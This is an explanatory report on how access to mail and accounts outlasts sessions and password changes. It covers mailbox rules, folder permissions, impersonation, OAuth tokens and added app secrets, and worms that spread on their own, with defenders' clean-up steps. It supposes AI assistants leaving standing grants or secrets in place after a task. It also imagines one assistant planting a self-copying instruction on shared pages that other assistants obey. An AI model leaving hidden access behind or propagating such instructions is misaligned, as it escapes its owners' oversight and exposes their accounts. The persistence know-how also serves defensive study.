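An assistant could cause a much milder version of this problem by copying the wrong person into an email thread. The message itself is only residue, but other people's replies may keep including that person. The user can't fix this by changing a setting, so they have to ask everyone to remove the address.

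### Rules that hide everything

The rules in the payment cases were selective, but Proofpoint found that rules in hijacked university accounts often had no conditions and deleted every incoming message or moved it to a folder such as Archive. The intruders wanted to send as many spam and scam messages as possible, including fake job offers to students, before the university closed the account. Hiding all incoming mail kept the owner from seeing bounced messages, complaints or warnings.

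These intruders expected the university to catch them fairly quickly. An inbox that suddenly receives nothing is much easier to notice than one missing four messages a month. Likewise, if an assistant mistakenly created a rule that archived everything, the user would probably notice within a day, but a rule that archived only one supplier's reminders could run unnoticed for a long time.

Missing mail reveals a rule only if somebody is using the mailbox. Proofpoint says that intruders also target the accounts of former students and retired staff, where they can operate for weeks or months because no one notices the missing mail. So how visible a rule is depends on the mailbox as well as on what the rule does. An assistant that creates a rule in an old billing mailbox that the company checks twice a year needs to tell somebody about it, even if the rule is very broad.

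ThreatRoundup's *A Rule Named ‘a’* (2026) summarises a November report by the security company Reco on another set of rules that hid all mail. An intruder took over eight Microsoft 365 accounts at one organisation, three on 23 October and five between 4 and 9 November. On each account, the intruder created a rule with a name of one to three characters and no conditions, so it deleted or archived all incoming mail. None of the rules forwarded mail. The median time from the first sign-in to the rule's creation was about seven minutes, and the shortest was 48 seconds.

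In Reco's sample of 501 rule changes at 46 organisations over 30 days, only the intruder's eight rules combined a very short name, no conditions, deletion or archiving, and the option that stops further rules from running. That combination therefore seems rare in normal use, but it describes one intruder's habits. The rules in TrendAI's payment case would not have matched it because they applied only to certain messages. A badly chosen rule from an assistant probably wouldn't match it either, since it would likely have a sensible name and at least one condition.

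Reco asked whether an AI agent had carried out the steps after sign-in because the takeovers were so fast and similar. It has moderate confidence that the intruder used a script, but only low confidence that AI was involved, because ordinary phishing kits and scripts could have produced the same evidence. A short program run eight times would be expected to create eight nearly identical rules. Speed doesn't help much to distinguish a script from an AI agent, and even the fastest of these rules took far longer than the five seconds that Proofpoint recorded in 2025.

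## Mailbox delegation and folder permissions

Access to someone else's mailbox lasts until somebody removes it. Government-backed intruders have set up this kind of access to keep reading other people's mail, and an assistant could leave it in place just by sharing a folder.

### Three ways into another mailbox

Exchange is Microsoft's mail system for organisations, which can use the cloud version, Exchange Online, or run it on their own servers. Microsoft's *Delegate access and EWS in Exchange* lists three ways to let one account use another's mailbox.

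Delegation lets someone act on a mailbox owner's behalf. For example, a receptionist can handle bookings for a conference room. The owner or an administrator chooses which folders the delegate can open and what the delegate can do there. A delegate may also have permission to send mail for the owner, and Outlook can then show the recipient both names.

A folder permission is narrower, letting a colleague open a particular folder but not send mail in the owner's name. An assistant would probably use one to give a bookkeeper access to the invoices folder. Setting the permission on Exchange's "Default" entry gives it to every signed-in user in the organisation. *Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against APT29*, a 2022 guide from the security company Mandiant, explains that Default normally has no access to a mailbox. Administrators often open calendars to all staff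 this way, though, so a change to Default isn't suspicious in itself.

Impersonation relies on a role that lets an account, usually one that belongs to a program, act as the owner of other mailboxes. An administrator assigns the role. A company might use it to archive everyone's mail or set out-of-office replies for people on holiday. Unless the administrator limits the role, it covers every mailbox in the organisation, as Microsoft's *Impersonation and EWS in Exchange* warns. If the program sends a message, the recipient can't tell that the owner didn't send it.

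### Why the owner's password no longer matters

In all three cases, the reader signs in with a different account from the owner's. Exchange checks that the reader's account has permission and doesn't use the owner's password, so resetting that password leaves the access in place.

Resetting the reader's password may not help much either, because an intruder who has opened a folder to Default can reach it from any other stolen account in the organisation. Access given to one named colleague is easier to contain, since an intruder would need that colleague's account.

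Under Mandiant's clean-up plan, the organisation changes passwords and cancels refresh tokens, the long-lived credentials that keep apps signed in. It then still has to review folder permissions and the list of accounts with the impersonation role.

When Cybersecurity Dive asked Microsoft about intruders changing folder permissions, the company replied that the technique only works if accounts have already been compromised. That is a fair point about prevention, since intruders must first get in some other way. But the technique could let them read the chief executive's mail through one weak account anywhere in the organisation. An agent doesn't need to compromise an account, because the user has already given it access to the mailbox.

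### Daily collection by APT29

*Remediation and Hardening Strategies for Microsoft 365 to Defend Against UNC2452* (Burns, McWhirt and colleagues, 2021) reported in March 2021 that intruders were changing folder permissions to keep access to mail. In October it also reported impersonation. UNC2452 was Mandiant's label for the group behind the SolarWinds intrusions discovered in 2020. Mandiant later merged it into APT29, the group that the US government holds responsible for those intrusions and links to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

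In the folder-permission cases that Mandiant describes, the intruder used an administrator's account to give every signed-in user access to folders in chosen mailboxes. The intruder then signed in every day with an account that had few privileges and downloaded messages. The intruder needed the administrator's account only once, so locking it afterwards wouldn't have stopped the downloads.

In the impersonation cases, the intruder took over an administrator's account and used it to give another account the impersonation role, with no limit on which mailboxes it covered. The intruder named the new role assignment to blend in with existing ones, then signed in to the second account almost every day and collected all the mail created since the last visit.

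Unlike a forwarding rule, a folder permission produces activity only when someone uses it, so a defender who looks between uses sees none. It also covers mail already in the folder, whereas a forwarding rule normally applies only to new messages. If an assistant shares a ten-year-old folder so that a bookkeeper can see this month's invoices, the bookkeeper can read all ten years of mail.

In *UNC3524*, Bienstock, Derr and colleagues (2022) describe intrusions aimed at executives and at staff who worked on mergers and acquisitions. The intruders also read the mail of IT security staff, probably to find out whether anyone had noticed them. They signed in with the targets' own passwords, accounts with the impersonation role, or app credentials. The researchers suggest that the intruders may have changed methods because routine changes to a company's systems kept cutting off their access. Standing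 access can apparently end by accident, but an owner can't rely on that.

Some of these intrusions went unnoticed for more than 18 months, compared with an average of 21 days for intrusions in 2021. The intruders also ran their tools on network equipment that can't run security software, which Bienstock and colleagues consider an important reason for their success, so the 18 months doesn't show how long a mailbox permission alone can stay hidden. Mandiant has since attributed these intrusions to APT29 too, so they aren't evidence that a separate group used impersonation.

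### Unit 26165 and the logistics firms

A different Russian service used mailbox permissions against companies involved in delivering aid to Ukraine. NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), a joint advisory published that May by 21 agencies from 11 countries, covers unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence, also known as APT28. The unit targeted dozens of organisations in 13 countries, including companies that moved goods by air, sea and rail.

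Investigators found that the unit had changed mailbox permissions at logistics firms so it could keep collecting email. It also sought access to accounts with details of aid shipments, such as the sender, the route and the cargo. In several cases, it returned periodically to collect the mail sent and received since its last visit. The agencies attribute its long-term success to long gaps between visits, the use of legitimate mail protocols, and internet connections close to the victim. They don't say how many firms the unit changed permissions at, and the number may be much smaller than the number it targeted.

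The agencies refer to an earlier report by Polish Cyber Command for the details. After getting into a mailbox, the intruder usually changed the Default permission on its folders from "None" to "Owner." The intruder could then read the mail from any compromised account in the organisation, even after losing direct access to the original mailbox. This didn't require an administrator's account, because Exchange normally lets people change permissions in their own mailboxes. An assistant with enough access to the user's mailbox might be able to make the same change.

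The Polish investigators also noticed that the intruder changed the permissions on all of a mailbox's folders within a few seconds, too fast for a person to do by hand. An assistant that misunderstood "share my invoices with the team" could change them just as quickly.

Other intruders have used similar access. NSA's *Russian GRU Conducting Global Brute Force Campaign* (2021) describes Russian military intelligence giving the impersonation role to a compromised account. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (2020) reports that a group called Magic Hound let accounts it controlled read other mailboxes and went through hundreds of messages. Gmail has delegation too, so the problem isn't limited to Exchange. These individual cases, mostly of espionage, show that several groups found mailbox permissions useful, but not how often intruders use them.

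### Logging the grant and logging its use

Giving someone access and using that access are separate events, and Exchange logs them differently.

When auditing is on, Exchange logs changes to folder permissions, including which folder changed and who gained access. When Mandiant wrote its guide, new customers had this auditing by default, but older ones had to turn it on for each mailbox. Microsoft now turns it on by default in every organisation, except for resource mailboxes such as those for meeting rooms. Administrators can also exempt particular users. Exchange also logged each new assignment of the impersonation role. These assignments should be uncommon in most organisations, so an alert for each one was practical.

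Use of this access was much harder to spot. In the folder cases, the daily visits appeared only in the sign-in log, as "non-interactive" sign-ins, the kind that programs make in the background. With impersonation, the log showed the intruder's account signing in, but Exchange recorded everything it then did in a mailbox under the owner's name, so owners appeared to be reading their own mail. Mandiant noticed that these entries lacked a session number, which might distinguish them from the owner's real activity, but hadn't checked whether harmless activity could also produce entries without one.

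Microsoft's current documentation classifies impersonated access as "Admin" activity, which doesn't match what Mandiant found. Microsoft may have changed the logging since then, or the documentation may describe how the logging is supposed to work. A defender who relied on the documented label could have missed the access in Mandiant's cases.

Exchange Online now also logs access to mail by default, but even an accurate entry may not show whether the access is a problem. If the bookkeeper's account opens the invoices folder on a Tuesday morning, the entry will look normal. To judge it, a reviewer has to know whether the bookkeeper should still have access, which means checking the original grant. Reviewing grants also involves far fewer records, since collecting invoices every working day for a year would produce about 250 visits, all of which could depend on a single permission change.

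If an assistant shares a folder while signed in as the user, the log will probably show the change as the user's. If a reviewer asks about it, the user may say they have never touched the folder's permissions, which would make the change look like a break-in.

The log is also less useful for old grants because Exchange deletes mailbox audit records after 90 days by default. If an assistant shares a folder with the bookkeeper in January, the entry is gone by May, but the bookkeeper can still open the folder. A periodic review of the folder's current permissions can find this access however old it is, although the reviewer may no longer be able to learn who granted it or why.

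Checking every folder in every mailbox takes so long that Mandiant recommends starting with a few well-known folders, such as the inbox, and looking more closely at any mailbox that seems suspicious. Its quick check looks for access given to everyone or to outsiders. This is sensible for finding the intruders in these cases, but it would miss a small grant of access, such as an invoices folder shared with one named bookkeeper.

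### The end of the impersonation role

Microsoft has since removed the impersonation role from Exchange Online. Its *Retirement of RBAC Application Impersonation in Exchange Online* (2024) says that the role gave broad access with few ways to limit it and little visibility outside Exchange. Microsoft planned to block new assignments from September 2024 and remove the role from February 2025. An update to its *Critical Update* (2024) confirms that the removal was complete by 13 March 2025.

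This ended the access of every account that depended on the role in Exchange Online, including any that administrators had forgotten. For programs that still need to work with many mailboxes, Microsoft directs developers to permissions that belong to a registered app, which administrators can limit to certain mailboxes. The removal applies only to the cloud service, so organisations that run their own Exchange servers, like those in the Polish cases, still have to check who holds the role. Delegation and folder permissions remain available in both versions.

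Microsoft is also closing Exchange Web Services (EWS), an older interface that programs use to reach mailboxes and that the intruders used in several of these cases. Microsoft began turning it off by default in Exchange Online on 1 October 2026. Administrators can turn it back on until 1 April 2027, when Microsoft shuts it down permanently. Exchange servers that organisations run themselves are not affected. Sellers (2026) points out in *Microsoft is now disabling Exchange Web Services (EWS) by default* that Apple's Mail and Calendar apps on the Mac still use EWS for Microsoft 365 work accounts, so the shutdown affects ordinary users too.

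Closing EWS removes one way to use a folder permission, but the permission remains. A colleague with access to a folder can still open it in Outlook, and so can an intruder using the colleague's account.

The shutdown has also shown how easily organisations lose track of programs that can reach their mail. Redmond (2026) writes in *Exchange Web Services Enters the Final Mile* that the effects still surprise some administrators, who may not have known that anything in their organisation used EWS. Microsoft had said as early as 2018 that it would stop developing the interface.

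## Tokens, app consent and app credentials

A program usually connects to a user's account through OAuth, a standard that lets the user grant access without giving the program their password. If an assistant connects an accounting program to a mailbox, the steps for disconnecting it depend on the mail service and the kind of app.

### What happens when a user connects an app

Google describes the process in its instructions for developers, and Microsoft's version is similar. For an accounting program that runs on its maker's servers, the steps are:

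1. The developer registers the program with Google and receives an identifier and a secret. The secret is in effect the program's own password.
2. When a user wants to connect a mailbox, the program sends the user to a Google page and asks for particular permissions, or scopes, such as reading mail.
3. The user signs in to Google and agrees. This is consent, and the permission that Google then records is the OAuth grant.
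4. Google sends the program a code, which the program exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
5. The program presents the access token whenever it asks Google for mail. The token works only within its scopes, so a calendar token can't open the user's contacts.
6. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get another one. The user doesn't have to do anything.

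Microsoft's access tokens last an hour by default. Its refresh tokens usually last 90 days, but an app receives a new one each time it uses the old one, according to Microsoft's documentation. An accounting program that checks for invoices every night could therefore keep its access for years. Google cancels a refresh token after six months without use, according to a developer guide from Nango, which sells software for connecting apps.

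Suppose the assistant's session closes at 3 p.m. The accounting program's current access token will expire by about 4 p.m., but the program can get another at any time. The short lifetime limits the damage if someone steals only an access token, but it doesn't end a connection that the user has forgotten.

Many assistants are themselves connected apps. A third-party assistant that summarises a week of Gmail messages needs its own access grant, which normally remains after the summary is done, even though the assistant changed nothing in the mailbox. Technically, the user created this access rather than the agent, but someone still has to remember to remove it.

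### Apps that act as themselves

The accounting program acts for one user, so it can access only what that user can access. Mandiant contrasts such "delegated" permissions with "application" permissions, which let an app work without a signed-in user. A company might give a backup program application permission to read all the company's mail. The program proves its identity with its own secret or certificate and doesn't depend on any employee's account.

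Google's nearest equivalent is a service account, which belongs to an app instead of a person. It has its own key, and nobody has to approve a consent page when it acts on its own behalf.

An app that has a secret may still act for a user rather than as itself. The accounting program does, and it needs its secret to get new tokens. A program that runs in a browser or on a phone can't keep a secret, so it generally does without one. Microsoft calls apps that can keep a secret "confidential clients" and the others "public clients," and it treats their tokens differently when a password changes.

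### What each clean-up step ends

| Step | App acting for a user | App acting as itself |
|---|---|---|
| The user changes the password | Gmail: tokens that can read mail stop working, with a few exceptions. Microsoft 365: apps with a secret keep their tokens, while apps without one lose tokens that came from a password sign-in | No effect |
| An administrator resets the password | Gmail: as above. Microsoft 365: apps with a secret also lose their tokens if the administrator uses the right website | No effect |
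| Someone revokes the user's sessions | Microsoft 365: all the user's refresh tokens stop working, but an access token may last up to an hour longer | No effect |
| Someone removes the grant | Google: the app's tokens for that user stop working at once. Microsoft 365: the permission goes, but tokens may need separate revocation | The permission goes, but a current access token may work until it expires |
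| Someone removes all the app's secrets and certificates | An app that needs a secret can't get new tokens, but the grant remains | The app can't get new tokens, but the permission remains |
| Someone deletes the app | The app can't get new tokens. Microsoft 365: an administrator can restore the app for 30 days | The same |

The "no effect" entries follow from how these apps work, since they have no user's password or session to lose.

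If a Gmail user changes the password, the accounting program stops reading mail until the user approves it again, but an Outlook password change doesn't stop the program, because the program has its own secret. Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016) described the Gmail rule to developers, and someone used to that rule could easily assume that Outlook works the same way.

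The Gmail rule also has gaps. Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* exempts programs built with Apps Script, Google's tool for small automations, even if they read mail. An assistant could well write such a script to file invoices. App passwords also keep working. Because the rule concerns permission to read mail, a program that can open only the user's files would probably keep its access.

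When an administrator resets a password in the Entra admin center (Entra is Microsoft's sign-in service) or the Microsoft 365 admin center, Microsoft cancels the tokens of apps with a secret, but a reset in the Azure portal doesn't cancel them. App tokens created when a user signs in with a fingerprint or a security key stay valid after the user changes their password, because the password wasn't used to create them. All tokens stay valid when a password expires.

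Revoking a user's sessions is more thorough. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, it cancels the refresh tokens that apps have for that user and the session cookies in the user's browser. Some apps can also cut off access tokens almost immediately instead of waiting for them to expire. But Microsoft can't directly end a session opened by another company's website, so a user who signed in to the accounting program's website with a Microsoft account may stay signed in there.

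Until this year, the Entra portal also had a button for revoking "multifactor authentication sessions," which worked only with one older way of requiring a second sign-in step. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Rationalizes Session Revocation for User Accounts* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that this caused confusion. An administrator who pressed the button may have ended fewer sessions than they thought. Microsoft planned to replace it from February 2026 with a button that ends all of a user's sessions.

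Removing the grant is the obvious choice for a user who just wants to disconnect one program, and Google makes this simple. Microsoft's guide for organisations that find a malicious app mainly covers disabling the app, replacing its secrets and deleting it. It doesn't cover what happens to existing tokens if someone only withdraws consent, so it is safer to revoke the tokens as well.

Deleting an app may not be final either. In *Remove Malicious Enterprise Applications and Service Account Principals CM0105*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends deleting a malicious app permanently or setting up an alert in case somebody restores it. If another company makes the app, an organisation can delete only its own copy, because Microsoft keeps the original in the developer's organisation and creates a local copy for each customer.

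### Extra keys to existing apps

APT29, the Russian group that used folder permissions and impersonation to collect mail, also used apps. In the cases Mandiant describes, the group took over an administrator's account, looked for apps that already had permission to read mail and files, and added its own secret or certificate to them. It could then sign in as the app and read any user's data without a second sign-in step.

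The group didn't need a new permission because the backup program was already supposed to be able to read everyone's mail. A reviewer who checked only the program's permissions would have found nothing wrong. To spot the problem, the reviewer would have had to notice that the program had two keys when it needed only one. The original key still worked, so the backups would have kept running normally.

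Microsoft's audit logs record each new secret or certificate. Most organisations add them rarely, so Mandiant recommends an alert for every addition. When Mandiant wrote its guide, the use of an added secret or certificate was harder to recognise, because the sign-in log showed the IP address an app had signed in from but not which secret or certificate it had used.

An agent could leave an extra secret behind without meaning any harm. Once someone adds a secret to an app in Microsoft 365, nobody can read its value back. An agent that has to repair a broken backup and can't find the old secret would naturally create a new one. When the backup works again and the task is finished, the old secret may still be valid, and the new one may also be in the agent's working files.

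### The old test app at Microsoft

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed an intrusion into its own systems by the same group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard. According to Microsoft, the intruders guessed the password of an account in an old test environment that didn't require a second sign-in step. They used that account to find and take over an old test app with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment.

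The intruders then created more apps and a new user account that consented to them. The old test app had enough authority to give the new apps access to mailboxes, and the intruders used the new apps to target corporate email. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January.

By that point, resetting the first account's password would have achieved little, because the intruders also had the test app, their own apps and a new user. Investigators had to find each of these separately. Microsoft points out that intruders who misuse OAuth can keep their access to apps even after they lose the account they started with.

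The test app existed before the intruders arrived. Somebody had presumably created it for ordinary work, and it kept its access after it was no longer needed. Microsoft says its current policies would require stronger protection if the same team set up the test environment today. Such policies help with new environments, but an organisation still has to find the old ones, and Microsoft advises looking closely at any permissions held by unused identities. Coding agents seem likely to add to this work, since setting up a test app is a normal part of checking whether a connection works.

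### An app that survived a password change

Proofpoint's *Beyond credentials* describes a smaller case. An intruder took over an employee's account, created mailbox rules and registered an app called "test" inside the organisation. The app had a secret and permission to read the employee's mail even when the employee wasn't signed in.

After about four days, someone changed the employee's password. Proofpoint then saw failed sign-in attempts from an address in Nigeria, which may have been the intruder trying the old password. The app was still active, though a responder could have taken those failures as proof that the password change had worked.

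The four days are the time before the password change. Proofpoint doesn't report how long the app lasted afterwards, or whether the intruder used it again. The two years mentioned in its article are how long the secret would have lasted in a demonstration its researchers built.

In the demonstration, the researchers changed a user's password and showed that their app could still read old and new mail. This fits Microsoft's rules, which let an app with a secret keep its access when users change their own passwords. Proofpoint says that such an app keeps its access until someone deletes it and withdraws its permissions, or its secret expires. That seems too strong for an app acting for a user. Under Microsoft's rules, revoking the user's sessions or resetting the password in the right admin center would cancel the app's refresh token. Proofpoint itself recommends revoking the user's tokens,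 along with removing the app's secrets and deleting the app.

Some evidence suggests that malicious apps can remain for years. *Hidden and Enabled*, a study of Microsoft 365 by the security company Cyera, found apps from attacks documented as early as 2019 still enabled in customers' systems. The attackers may have abandoned these apps long before, so the finding is evidence that organisations rarely clean up apps, not of how long intruders use them.

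### Tokens from a genuine sign-in

An intruder can sometimes get tokens without creating an app. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) describes a phishing service that became one of the most widely used of its kind. It tricked people into completing a real Microsoft sign-in that gave the intruder the resulting tokens, as the security company mnemonic explains. The victim had checked the address of a genuine Microsoft page and passed the second sign-in step, so the usual advice about fake sign-in pages was of limited help.

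The EvilTokens phishing service compromised more than 12,000 inboxes at 10,000 organisations, according to Microsoft figures reported in Ticong's *EvilTokens Attack Hits 12,000 Microsoft 365 Inboxes* (2026). IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026) reports that the service had been active since February and included an AI assistant that read a victim's mail to work out who in the company could move money. An intruder with such help may need only brief access to do serious damage.

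Microsoft and its partners disrupted the service in September 2026. TechSpot's *Microsoft takes down EvilTokens service* (2026) counts 50 seized websites, and Fadilpašić's *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts* (2026) reports two arrests. Seizing a website doesn't cancel the tokens that criminals have already collected, so each affected organisation still has to cancel them. Changing the victim's password may be enough, depending on how the victim signed in, but revoking their sessions is safer because it covers every case in Microsoft's rules.

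### Salesloft Drift and its customers' tokens

In August 2025, intruders used OAuth tokens that customers had created for an ordinary purpose. Many companies had connected Drift, an AI agent that chats with potential buyers, to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, therefore held tokens for their data.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that intruders used these tokens to export large amounts of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. A Google analyst told CyberScoop, in *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given the intruders access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. Another Google analyst put the number of potentially affected organisations at over 700,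 while Salesforce referred only to "a small number of customers." These may not conflict, since Google's figure counts organisations that the intruders might have reached.

The intruders used a connection that the customers had set up themselves. Both companies agreed that the intruders hadn't exploited a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The intruders also took mail from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

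Changing every employee's password would not have addressed the source of the problem, which was at Salesloft. The thefts stopped on 20 August, when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Customers could have disconnected Drift earlier, but had little reason to until Salesloft's first alert on 19 August.

The intruders also searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Revocation didn't affect these, so any they found would keep working until the customer replaced them. When CyberScoop published its report, Google's investigators hadn't seen anyone use these credentials.

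Google first believed the theft affected only Salesforce connections. On 28 August it told customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. To follow that advice, a company needed to know everything its staff had ever connected to Drift.

### An employee's trial of an AI tool

Context.ai's *Security Update* says that an intruder probably stole OAuth tokens belonging to some of the AI company's consumer users and used one to get into the Google Workspace of Vercel, a company that hosts websites and apps. Vercel wasn't a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up for Context.ai's AI office tool with a work account and chosen "Allow All" when it asked for permissions. The break-in began with this grant, which may not have been on any list of suppliers.

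According to Vercel (2026), the intruder took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the intruder reached some of Vercel's internal systems and decrypted environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they run. Vercel says it didn't classify these variables as sensitive. Trend Micro dates the first use of the token to March 2026 and Vercel's public disclosure to 19 April.

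Context.ai, which had an interest in saying so, adds that Vercel's own settings seem to have let the employee grant such broad access. One employee's click gave an outside company access to a corporate account, and the account's security then depended partly on that company's security for as long as the grant lasted. Someone reviewing Vercel's contracts would have found no agreement with Context.ai, and would have had to look at the apps that employees had connected to their Google accounts.

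The number of such connections appears to be growing quickly. Material Security (2026), a vendor that studied 22,332 connected apps, reports that 91% of the AI and automation apps among them had appeared in the previous 16 months. It also reports that nearly half had been dormant for 90 days or more.

How long an unused app keeps its access depends on the platform and on whether the app acts for a user. After 90 days without use, an app acting for a Microsoft user would normally have lost its refresh token, while the equivalent app on Google would have about three months left. An app that acts as itself isn't subject to either limit and can resume at any time, provided its secret hasn't expired.

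In late November 2026, Google announced new controls on how AI assistants access Gmail and its other work apps. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents that use this data.

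## Effects that spread to other accounts and systems

An effect is self-propagating if it would keep producing similar effects elsewhere even after whoever started it stopped. An intruder can also spread by using one person's mailbox to trick a colleague and then signing in to the colleague's mailbox, but this spread is not self-propagating because it ends when the intruder stops.

The test concerns only the original actor. A chain can pass even if it depends on other people, such as recipients who click a link, because they will keep clicking after the attacker stops. A forwarding rule fails no matter how many messages it sends, because it doesn't create rules in other mailboxes.

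The energy-sector intrusion spread from one victim to colleagues by phishing, but it is an unclear example of an effect that keeps spreading after the attacker stops. The attacker replied to people who doubted the emails, which suggests that a person was running the operation. If that person had stopped, the emails might have collected a few more passwords, but nobody would have been there to use them.

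An assistant could accidentally start a chain of actions by other assistants. Suppose a company's assistants all read a set of shared project pages, and one assistant writes a note there with an instruction to copy it onto every new page. Other assistants that follow the instruction would keep making copies long after the first assistant's task ended.

### When a chain grows

Whether a chain grows depends on how many new cases each case causes on average. Suppose every hijacked mailbox sends a phishing email to 40 contacts. If 2% of them lose their accounts as a result, each case causes 0.8 new ones. If 3% do, each case causes 1.2. Starting from 100 hijacked mailboxes, the number of new cases in each round would be:

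| Average | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 64 | 51 | 33 | 11 |
| 1.2 | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 | 249 | 619 |

If each affected mailbox leads to 0.8 more on average, a chain that starts with 100 mailboxes dies out after reaching about 500 in total. If each leads to 1.2 more, the total passes 3,200 by round 10 and is still rising. Real chains slow down eventually, because the same people start to receive the email twice and defenders react.

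A change of one percentage point in the success rate can determine whether each affected account spreads the effect to more or fewer than one other account on average, and so whether the spread grows or dies out. Capping outgoing mail at 30 recipients would also stop the growth, by lowering that average from 1.2 to 0.9.

The average number of new mailboxes that each compromised mailbox leads to does not reliably predict what happens after a single case. If that average is 1.2 and each recipient's chance of falling for the email is independent, a chain that starts from one mailbox still dies out by chance about two times in three. The average also doesn't measure how long each round takes, which might be a week for a person and a few minutes for a program.

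Growth and self-propagation are separate properties. A program that copies itself is self-propagating even if each copy makes an average of only 0.8 new ones and the program eventually dies out. A group of attackers could also keep that average above 1 by spreading a program entirely by hand.

### Spread by hand

Bursztein and colleagues compared 3,000 contacts of people whose Google accounts had been hijacked with 3,000 randomly chosen active users. Over the next 60 days, hijackers took over the contacts' accounts 36 times as often. They conclude that hijackers choose their next targets from a victim's contacts, probably because people are more likely to trust a familiar sender and spam filters are less likely to block one.

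The figure of 36 is less precise than it looks. The study doesn't give the underlying counts, but at its overall hijacking rate, one or two of the random users would have lost their accounts in 60 days, compared with about 60 of the contacts. One more case among the random users would have changed the ratio a lot. Some contacts may also have been likely targets anyway, for instance because they were at the same university as the victim. Still, these doubts seem too small to explain the whole difference. More direct evidence comes from 200 reported messages sent from hijacked accounts, of which 35% were phishing and the rest asked for money.

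This spread depended on people doing the work manually. The researchers briefly watched five hijackers, who started at about the same time each day, took the same one-hour lunch break and did little at weekends.

Proofpoint describes a payroll fraud attempt in which an intruder moved from one account to another within a company. The intruder took over an accounting specialist's mailbox, created a rule to archive any replies about the coming phishing email, and sent that email to 45 colleagues. The chief executive's assistant opened the attachment, which gave the intruder control of a second account. The intruder used that account to create a rule hiding mail about payroll enrolment and to write to the payroll specialist to try to set up a fraudulent change.

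Proofpoint reports that the intruder took over only one new account with the 45 emails. The intruder needed only one account that the payroll specialist would trust, and moved on to the fraud after getting it. If the intruder had given up then, both rules would have kept hiding mail, but neither could have taken over a third account.

Some intruders send far more emails. In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, describes an intruder who sent almost 3,000 from one Microsoft 365 account to people inside and outside the organisation. Almost 30 of the organisation's employees received the phishing email, and at least three clicked the link. The number of outsiders who clicked is unknown. Clicking the link doesn't necessarily compromise an account, but at that volume, one success in every 3,000 emails would keep the average at about one new compromised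 account for each existing one.

Talos saw phishing from hijacked accounts in one in three incidents it handled that quarter, up from one in four in the previous quarter. It handles incidents when an organisation calls for help, so the share among all break-ins could be quite different.

Cisco Talos found that missing limits on outgoing mail helped intruders spread in almost 15% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. One intruder sent more than 6,600 phishing and spam emails from a single mailbox. Talos also describes a campaign, aimed mainly at Australian organisations, that takes new targets from the contact lists of each mailbox it captures. The campaign began in April and was still running in late June.

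That campaign is hard to classify. Software generates a tailored document for each target, but Talos writes that "the adversary" then tries the stolen password, creates the hiding rules and sends the next emails, which could mean either people or a program. If a program does all of this, the campaign passes the test for self-propagation, but if people do it, the campaign ends when they stop.

### The Google Docs worm

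In May 2017, many people received what looked like an invitation from someone they knew to open a Google Doc. According to Google (2017), the link led to an app that asked for access to the recipient's account. If the recipient agreed, the app sent the same invitation to everyone it could find in their contacts. It could keep spreading this way without further action by its creator, as long as new recipients agreed.

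Google ended the campaign within an hour by removing the fake pages and apps and revoking all the access users had granted. Google says fewer than 0.1% of its users were affected. The Journal (2017) reports that Gmail had more than a billion users, so the worm could have reached about a million accounts in that hour, though the true number may be much lower.

The worm's rapid spread also made it easy to notice, as it does for any chain in which each account infects well over one other on average. A researcher quoted by The Journal suspected that the worm was "undone by its own success." The email security company Cloudmark (2017) began marking the messages as spam within a minute of their first appearance, and thought that the same trick might have lasted much longer against a few chosen targets.

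Every case depended on apps registered with Google, so Google could cut them all off centrally. Removing the app would have ended its access to one victim's account without affecting the invitations it had already sent. After Google intervened, victims didn't have to do anything more, although nobody could take back the contact details the app had read.

### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Programmers build much of their software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. The largest collection of JavaScript packages is npm. When a maintainer publishes a new version of a package, other people's systems may install it without anyone looking at it.

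The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 stole credentials from developers' systems and used them to publish infected versions of other packages that the developers maintained, so anyone who installed one could become the next source. The worm could spread through a routine installation, without asking each victim to agree to something as the Google Docs worm did. In *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*, Trent (2026) observes that attackers can stop directing such an attack manually once they have gained initial access.

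CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 500 compromised packages. Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 packages and more than 500 infected versions. CISA's figure may therefore be a count of versions, since the worm could infect one package several times.

GitHub learned of the worm on 14 September. It removed more than 500 compromised packages and blocked new uploads containing known signs of the malware, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. GitHub gives no date for the last infection. CISA issued its alert on 23 September and told organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately, so the clean-up took longer than the hour Google needed.

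Blocking the known signs of an attack doesn't stop a version that looks different. mnemonic's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 supply chain campaign rapidly spreading through npm packages and GitHub* describes a wave that began on 21 November 2025 and hit about 700 packages or versions within days. Stolen data from hundreds of users turned up in more than 25,000 code repositories.

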